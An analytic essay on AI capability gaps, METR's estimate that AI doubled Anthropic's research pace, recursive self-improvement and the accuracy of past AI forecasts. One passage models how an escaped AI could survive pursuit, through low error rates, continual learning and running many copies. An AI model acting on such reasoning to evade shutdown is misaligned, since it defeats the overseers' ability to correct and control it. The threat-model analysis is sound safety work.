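Engineers often count reliability in nines. An office that processes 1,000 invoices a day gets 100 wrong at 90% reliability, 10 at 99% and one at 99.9%. Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. There is reason to think each takes about as much effort as the last.

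METR's success curve can be rearranged to give the length of task, *t*, that a model completes with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>1/β</sup>

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. Near 100%, each extra nine of reliability divides the bracketed term by about ten, so it divides the task length by 10<sup>1/β</sup>. With Claude Mythos's β of about 0.8, that factor is about 18. Models would need just over four doublings of the time horizon to offset this, so at 3.6 months per doubling, each extra nine would take about 15 months.

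The table applies the formula to Mythos and to the best models in METR's November study, assuming that the slope has stayed the same.

| Success rate | Claude Mythos | Best models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 65 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 11 seconds | 26 seconds |

On this curve, models would reach 99.9% success on week-long tasks in a little under four years. That is slow, but the gap would be one of degree. The outlook is worse for real work, where the curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures is flatter. Each additional nine of reliability there takes about five doublings, and agents had a 90% horizon of only about five minutes.

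The lower rows of the table are extrapolations, and METR's tasks can't confirm them. Six attempts at each of 228 tasks make 1,368 runs, in which a model with 99.9% reliability would fail once or twice, while a single faulty task would produce six failures. The curve could also level off. If a model misunderstands one instruction in 50 however short the task is, its reliability can't exceed 98%, even if its time horizon grows.

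A second pass over a model's work is probably a much cheaper way to cut the error rate tenfold than training a better model, provided that it doesn't repeat the first pass's mistakes. Lean checks mathematical proofs almost perfectly, so a model that gets most proofs wrong can still produce one that people can trust, but there is no comparable checker for a company's accounts.

### The case that ordinary research is enough

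Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott considered how large an advance would be needed for each ability on which GPT-5 lost marks. They distinguished between ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" such as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the transformer. They found that none of the abilities clearly required a paradigm shift.

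| Missing ability | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of the SPACE test and GPT-5 scored 70.8%; people average 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
| Intuitive physics | Best models barely beat chance on IntPhys 2 | Probably ordinary engineering |
| Spatial working memory | GPT-4o scored 38.8% on MindCube and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below people | Ordinary engineering |
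| Accurate recall | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of SimpleQA questions; Claude models gave far fewer | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing | Voice models from a start-up, Sesame, beat those of the largest companies | Ordinary engineering |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

They also show that what looks like a gap in one ability can be a gap in another. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text. Enlarging an ARC-AGI puzzle without changing its logic made models do much worse. Both results suggest that the models could reason well enough but had trouble seeing the puzzle.

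The argument is good where scores were already rising. On SPACE, models gained 27 points in 15 months and had 18 left to gain. The argument is weaker for intuitive physics, where Khoja and Hiscott had no upward trend to cite and relied on the general observation that better models improve at many things together. For continual learning, they cite the attention companies are giving the problem and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that existing ideas, such as updating a model's weights while it reads, might be enough. Companies have a lot of money at stake in solving the problem, but that doesn't show when, or whether, they will succeed.

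Khoja gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% on the full definition by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. If the chance of success were the same every month, a 50% probability by the end of 2028 would not grow to 80% until early 2033, so he must expect the monthly chance to rise. That is reasonable if researchers close the easier gaps first and companies keep spending more.

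Models have already overcome other apparent limits. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that about two years ago he asked Amodei why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Reinforcement learning, larger models and tools such as Lean have since removed much of that limitation in mathematics. These successes are a somewhat misleading guide to the remaining gaps, because the easiest gaps tend to close first. Continual learning remains a gap several years after people began naming it as a problem.

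Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, takes a position between the two camps. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the problems "tractable, but they're still difficult", so he disagrees with Khoja and Hiscott mainly about timing. The writer Scott Alexander is more open to the possibility of a deeper obstacle. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and lists a memory problem that notes can't fix among the reasons it might take longer.

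### Dangers that would remain

Even if all three gaps never closed, models could still carry out serious cyber attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in about 15 hours, so it did not need to learn over months. An attacker can make up for unreliability by trying again. Poor generalisation would help defenders whose systems are unusual, but most organisations run the same few operating systems and much of the same software. Finding a faster way to break a code would require some original mathematics, which models with fixed weights have already produced in other areas.

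In biology, a model that is right nine times in ten may be very useful to a trained scientist who can recognise the wrong answers, but of little use to a beginner who can't. Weak generalisation might protect more against new kinds of weapon than against known ones, since a new weapon is by definition further from the training data.

The gaps would matter most for a lasting loss of control. Suppose an escaped model has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that lets people find it and shut it down. Its chance of surviving for a year is 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or about 2.6%. If the daily risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 69%. Continual learning would help the model keep up with the people hunting it. Copies could partly make up for both unreliability and a lack of continual learning. If 100 copies each had an independent 2.6% chance of surviving the year, the probability that at least one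 would survive is about 92%, though identical models would probably make many of the same mistakes.

A brief loss of control, like the three-day attack on Hugging Face, needs none of this.

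## Could AI research done by AI close the remaining gaps quickly?

AI researchers are trying to fix models' weak judgement, unreliability and lack of continual learning. If models became very good at AI research before they overcame their other weaknesses, they could help close the remaining gaps, possibly much faster than past trends suggest. Those trends come from years when people did nearly all the research.

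In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez describes a feedback loop in which each model does more of the coding and experimenting than the last, so its successor arrives sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that this was already speeding up the company's work, although no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people.

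### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

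METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
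| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

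METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Rodriguez reports that one researcher told METR the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

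Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could help other companies go faster. He may be right, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

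Anthropic's earlier public statements understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though a planned sale of shares to the public gave it a reason to exaggerate. In August, it wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

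The factor of 2 matters because it is part of the threshold for AI research in Anthropic's policy, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 2 November that it might be close to the threshold, then treated the threshold as met in a revised filing on 10 November. That decision also took into account what Anthropic expects from its next models, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.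 McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis.

### What a faster pace does to a four-year gap

A gap that would take four years to close at the old pace would take about 2.1 years (4 / 1.9) at a constant 1.9 times that pace.

If the pace starts at 1.9 and doubles every year, the progress made after *t* years, measured in years at the old pace, is

1.9 × (2<sup>*t*</sup> − 1) / ln 2

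This reaches 4 after about 1.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for other starting paces from METR's analysis.

| Present pace | Time if the pace stays constant | Time if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 2.8 times | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters a lot if the pace stays constant, because the slowest case then takes more than two years longer than the fastest. If the pace keeps doubling, the difference is less than a year, and the gap would close in under two years even at METR's lowest estimate of the pace. However, METR measured the present pace and has much less evidence about how it will change.

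### Faster researchers and faster progress

Researchers who work twice as fast don't double the pace of progress, because they still have to wait for experiments and because part of the progress comes from using more computing power to train each model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the speed-up that researchers must be getting. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

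1. Better models come from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need a speed-up of 4 to 9 times.
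3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. After several months of this, the speed-up needed may be about 10 times.

If training compute and algorithms each provided half of the progress at the old pace, each contributed 0.5 to a total of 1. Doubling the total to 2 while compute still contributes 0.5 requires algorithms to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before.

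The same assumptions also give the overall pace for a given labour speed-up *L*:

overall pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × *L*<sup>*a*</sup>

The variable *a* is the weight of labour in finding better algorithms. It is ½ in Cotra's example. A value of ⅓ would mean experiments matter more. The table leaves out her third step, so it somewhat overstates how much a speed-up would help after many months.

| Labour speed-up | Overall pace, *a* = ½ | Overall pace, *a* = ⅓ |
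|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 2.8 times |

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That would fit METR's estimate of the overall pace and Cotra's figure of 10 times. However, Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

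People may also be reporting how much faster they do each task rather than how much more their work is worth. In a broader survey of AI users, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. If Anthropic's figure of 12 were double the true value for this reason, the formula with *a* = ½ would give an overall pace of 1.7 times.

Records of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as effective. But AI-written code may well be longer than necessary, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. Even if researchers' work were sped up by a factor of just over 2,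 the overall pace of research would rise by only about 20%.

So the staff's estimates agree with METR's conclusion but can't establish it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI doubles the pace of AI research, that speed-up could hold steady, fade or keep growing. This depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research output and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

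Suppose an AI company has a fixed supply of chips, and its latest doubling in the efficiency of its algorithms took six months. Suppose also that each doubling gives it four times as much AI labour, because it can run more copies and each works better. If labour and experiments are equally important, research output then doubles. If each doubling in efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.5 / 2, or 75%, of the time. The doublings would take 6 months, 4.5 months, 3.4 months and so on. An endless series of them would take only 24 months in total, though in reality something would run out first.

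If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, each takes 25% longer than the last, and the loop slows down. In the first case, the loop also slows down if each doubling only doubles AI labour, because the research required rises 1.5 times while research output rises only 1.4 times.

Researchers call the accelerating case a software-only singularity because it needs no extra hardware. Nobody outside the companies has good measurements of the two quantities that decide whether it happens. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident, and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Its details on bottlenecks are redacted, so there is the least public evidence for the part of the argument that needs it most.

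### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

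Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027. They reached that view by comparing several methods:

| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing what to investigate keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported labour speed-ups keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
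| Automation levels | Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude does follows its recent trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point on the ECI keeps adding more to the speed-up | December 2027, or July 2027 if all the speed-up came in the past year |
| Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

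The method based on research taste gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. The methods based on research taste, labour uplift and automation levels all leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late. The labour uplift date could instead be too early, because employees may overstate how much AI helps them.

The February date comes from running the AI Futures Model with many plausible sets of inputs and keeping only the runs that match METR's finding. In a typical remaining run, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a median human researcher at choosing what to investigate. This is hard to reconcile with other evidence. OpenAI's researchers still thought they chose better than their models, and METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of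 training. When the forecasters also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2 times, the predicted dates moved later.

Filtering also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. METR would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, in which case AI would have contributed a factor of about 1.24. When a measurement is very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. Lifland and colleagues are looking for the fault in their model and describe that work as highly preliminary.

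Most of these six dates rely on data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it, so they are not independent confirmations of 2027, and a single error could move several of them at once. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

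#### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's automation index measures what share of the work on building a new model is led by Claude. The share rose from about zero at the start of 2026 to 3% in March and 26% in August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said that without intervention, models might train the next generation with no human oversight as early as 2027.

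A straight line through the March and August figures rises 4.6 points a month and reaches 100% in December 2027. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's date and with Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, relayed by thezvi, that research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. But the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures reaches 90% in March 2027 and then levels off.

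Claude could also reach 100% on the index without being a superhuman researcher, because people still supervise the work it leads and may be supplying the judgement it lacks. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the last few per cent could take much longer than the trend line suggests.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler reading of the AECI scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord estimates that progress is about 1.4 times the old pace after allowing for that jump.

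METR's steeper line rises about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At 1.4 times that earlier rate, the index would rise about 21 points in a year, so by this rough calculation a jump of roughly eight points would account for the difference.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump and a steeper slope together fitted well. In those versions, the slope after the jump is 1.63 or 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently. If so, the average understates the present speed, and progress is still accelerating. The error bars are wide enough that the change in slope could also be partly noise.

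Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the public scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but readers who accept it have to rely on evidence they can't see instead of the public scores.

The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is a separate reason for doubt. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later growth look too fast, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its growth is weaker evidence of how fast the whole field can go.

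#### The effect of spending

Imas and Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR rejects training compute as the cause, but that answers only part of their argument, because companies also spend money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. According to dprkay, 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other ranked it in the top two.

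Spending on such a scale requires revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. The companies spend part of that revenue on more computing power.

AI and spending can both cause the same acceleration. When a company pays for ten times as many agents, the agents do the extra research, but the company's budget makes it possible. The acceleration that comes from buying more agents stops growing when the budget does, though better agents could continue to speed up research at a constant budget. dprkay thinks OpenAI's heaviest users, already at over $7,000 a day, have room for only a few more doublings, even if the true cost is a tenth of that. Cheaper models would allow more.

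### Which gaps would close faster?

The AECI mostly measures tasks that a computer can check, so METR's estimate applies to well-specified work. Nobody has shown that judgement or success in messy jobs has also started to improve twice as fast. In October, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of their two- to four-hour research tasks without help. But the index can also miss real advances. Rodriguez points out that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

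Faster research should help most where researchers can test an idea on a computer and see the result within hours. This is probably true of improving planning in cyber attacks and reducing errors in code. It might also be true of continual learning, if researchers find a quick way to measure it.

Closing other gaps requires waiting, for instance while a model spends months in a job or cells grow in a laboratory. If a gap would take four years to close, half of it waiting and half research, and the research becomes 1.9 times as fast, the total falls to 2 + 2 / 1.9, or just over three years. It would fall to 2.1 years if the waiting sped up too. Even infinitely fast research would leave the two years of waiting, unless the AI found a way to avoid it.

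## How accurate have forecasts based on gaps been?

It is too early to score the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but many older predictions can now be checked. Forecasters have usually expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Their record on AI's effects in the real world is mixed, and they have made large errors in both directions on dangerous capabilities.

Older forecasts erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. The experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of, because AI had still not reached it.

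### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% for June 2022, but a single model, Minerva, had by then raised the record from 7% to 50.3%.

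The second year went better for some forecasters. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the record on MATH reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his forecast, and that the crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did. He ranked AI experts third and, in last place, superforecasters, who have unusually good records on questions such as elections and wars. But he was grading himself, and some of the forecasts he ranked were for 2024, so he had to compare those with Metaculus's expectations rather than with results.

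Those forecasts came from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The results have since supported his ranking of experts above superforecasters on AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about all technology. Over all 38 questions scored so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

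A later group's forecasts were much more accurate. In AI Digest's survey, 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
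| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because some of its questions were faulty. Epoch AI doubted that such questions had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit found enough of them to limit a perfect model to about 84%. The survey drew mostly on people who follow AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They may have forecast so well because they were not representative of experts in general.

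#### The 24-hour time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above roughly 40. The longest reported at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to 12.

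By March, Cotra had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her estimate was much too low and that she expected more than 100 hours by December. METR's November study put the best models at about 40 hours. That is near the top of her original range but far below her revised estimate, so she may have overcorrected, although the tasks had also changed.

Cotra also worked out what she would have predicted by extending a trend from five hours. The long-run doubling time of seven months gives 16 hours by the end of 2026, the faster rate since 2024 gives 43, and the rate during 2025 alone gives 54. Her forecast of 24 hours was a cautious compromise between the slow and fast trends. Using the trend since 2024 would have come much closer to the November result.

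#### Unsolved mathematics

The largest forecasting error was about unsolved problems, where a correct answer is hard to find but a computer can often check it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was less pessimistic. Its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

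OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A 60% chance by 2040 would imply about a 6% chance in 2026 if the yearly chance were constant. Todd, who had predicted faster progress than most of the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that a model might solve hard problems with known answers well before it had new insights, but in mathematics the gap between the two turned out to be small.

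### Effects in the real world

Even people who expected fast progress underestimated AI companies' revenue. All revenue figures below are annualised (a recent month's revenue times 12, or a recent quarter's times 4).

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 (April 2025): OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
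| AI 2027: revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters: revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Expert panel: share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI Digest survey: Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

Part of the first error came from the survey, which listed revenue as $4.7 billion when it was closer to $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. In the same survey, Cotra overestimated scores on most benchmarks and underestimated revenue by almost half, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that models do better on tests than in business.

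Revenue grew quickly without large effects on employment or economic output. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters had expected no large effects by now. Public concern about technology rose much less than the survey predicted.

Predictions about particular tasks give a better idea of what agents can do. In January Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem of the year's mathematical olympiad and probably made a passable visual novel. It had also met, at least in spirit, her standard for doing mathematics that a top journal would publish, though perhaps not her standard for writing the paper. Nobody had documented an AI system organising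 a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra's probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December and, if they came at an even pace, about three by mid-August. AI had managed roughly four by then, which fits her view that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But with so few tasks, rescoring one from "probably" to "no" would remove the difference. Cotra also relied heavily on two AI models to help with the scoring, and one of them, Claude Fable, counted tasks as done more readily than she did. She cautions that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

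### Forecasts that were too fast

Intelligibberish's blog post *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) quotes the AI 2027 forecasters' own grading of their predictions for 2025, which found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* adds that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed, and attributes most of the difference to the forecasters' revised estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

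Todd reports that by August 2026 the forecasters put the overall pace higher, at 70% to 90% of what AI 2027 predicted, and in November they judged that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would become March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would fall between June 2027 and January 2028. These dates assume that the whole scenario slows down by the same proportion, which AI 2027 doesn't claim.

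The scenario also described the course of events its authors thought was the single most likely. When a forecast has a long tail of slow outcomes, the most likely date comes before the median, so they expected that reality would probably be slower than the story. In 2025 they moved their median forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

Company leaders have missed some dates more plainly. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists as failures Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months and Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2025. Musk has pushed his date back by a year several times. The blog also calls the industry's promise of a "year of the AI agent" overhyped. That is fair as an impression, but the promise contained no number to check. Amodei's prediction did contain one, although a company whose engineers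 all use coding agents could reach 90% long before the rest of the world.

### Dangerous capabilities

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

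Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial in which 153 beginners worked towards producing a virus. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of participants would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Forecasters (median) | Internet only | Internet and language models |
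|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 of the 77 participants with language models would have succeeded, but only four did. Chance can't explain an error that large. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, possibly because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it is for beginners. Superforecasters came closest, although they had done worst on the benchmarks.

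The two biological forecasts therefore erred in opposite directions within a year. A model could pass the written test with knowledge alone, while the trial also required a person with practical skill. In the first study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. A model did match them, yet the later panel still put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 0.2% after seeing the trial's results. The panels had different members, so these estimates don't necessarily contradict each other, but experts may be less alarmed when a model passes a test than they expected to be.

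Whether a forecast was right can depend on which outcome it is judged against. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to High during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first raised the rating as a precaution, and the trial that summer found no clear benefit for beginners. The forecasters may therefore have been right about the models' ability even though they were wrong about the rating.

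Forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly models' hacking ability would improve. Besides the error on Cybench, AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, but two did. Some survey respondents were partly forecasting how companies would behave, since they thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores to avoid scrutiny.

Predictions of actual catastrophes are almost impossible to score this way. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control during 2026. If none occurs, that forecast will have been only slightly more accurate than a forecast of 5%, because a 99.5% chance of no loss of control is close to a 95% chance.

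### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

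That rule is generous to the leaders. A promise that takes 18 months instead of six is off by a factor of three, and many forecasters would look good if they were allowed that much error. Leaders also rarely give probabilities, and people remember some of their remarks better than others, whereas panel members all have to answer the same questions.

Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts, which he calls rushed, were within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. He had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He attributes his errors mostly to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also treated small rises in low scores as unimportant, although going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

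If other forecasters had the same doubt about the trend, their many underestimates are largely one mistake repeated across benchmarks. They are then much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than errors with separate causes would be. A forecaster who has since adopted the faster trend has already corrected for the mistake, and moving the predicted dates even earlier would count the same evidence twice.

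### How far to correct a forecast

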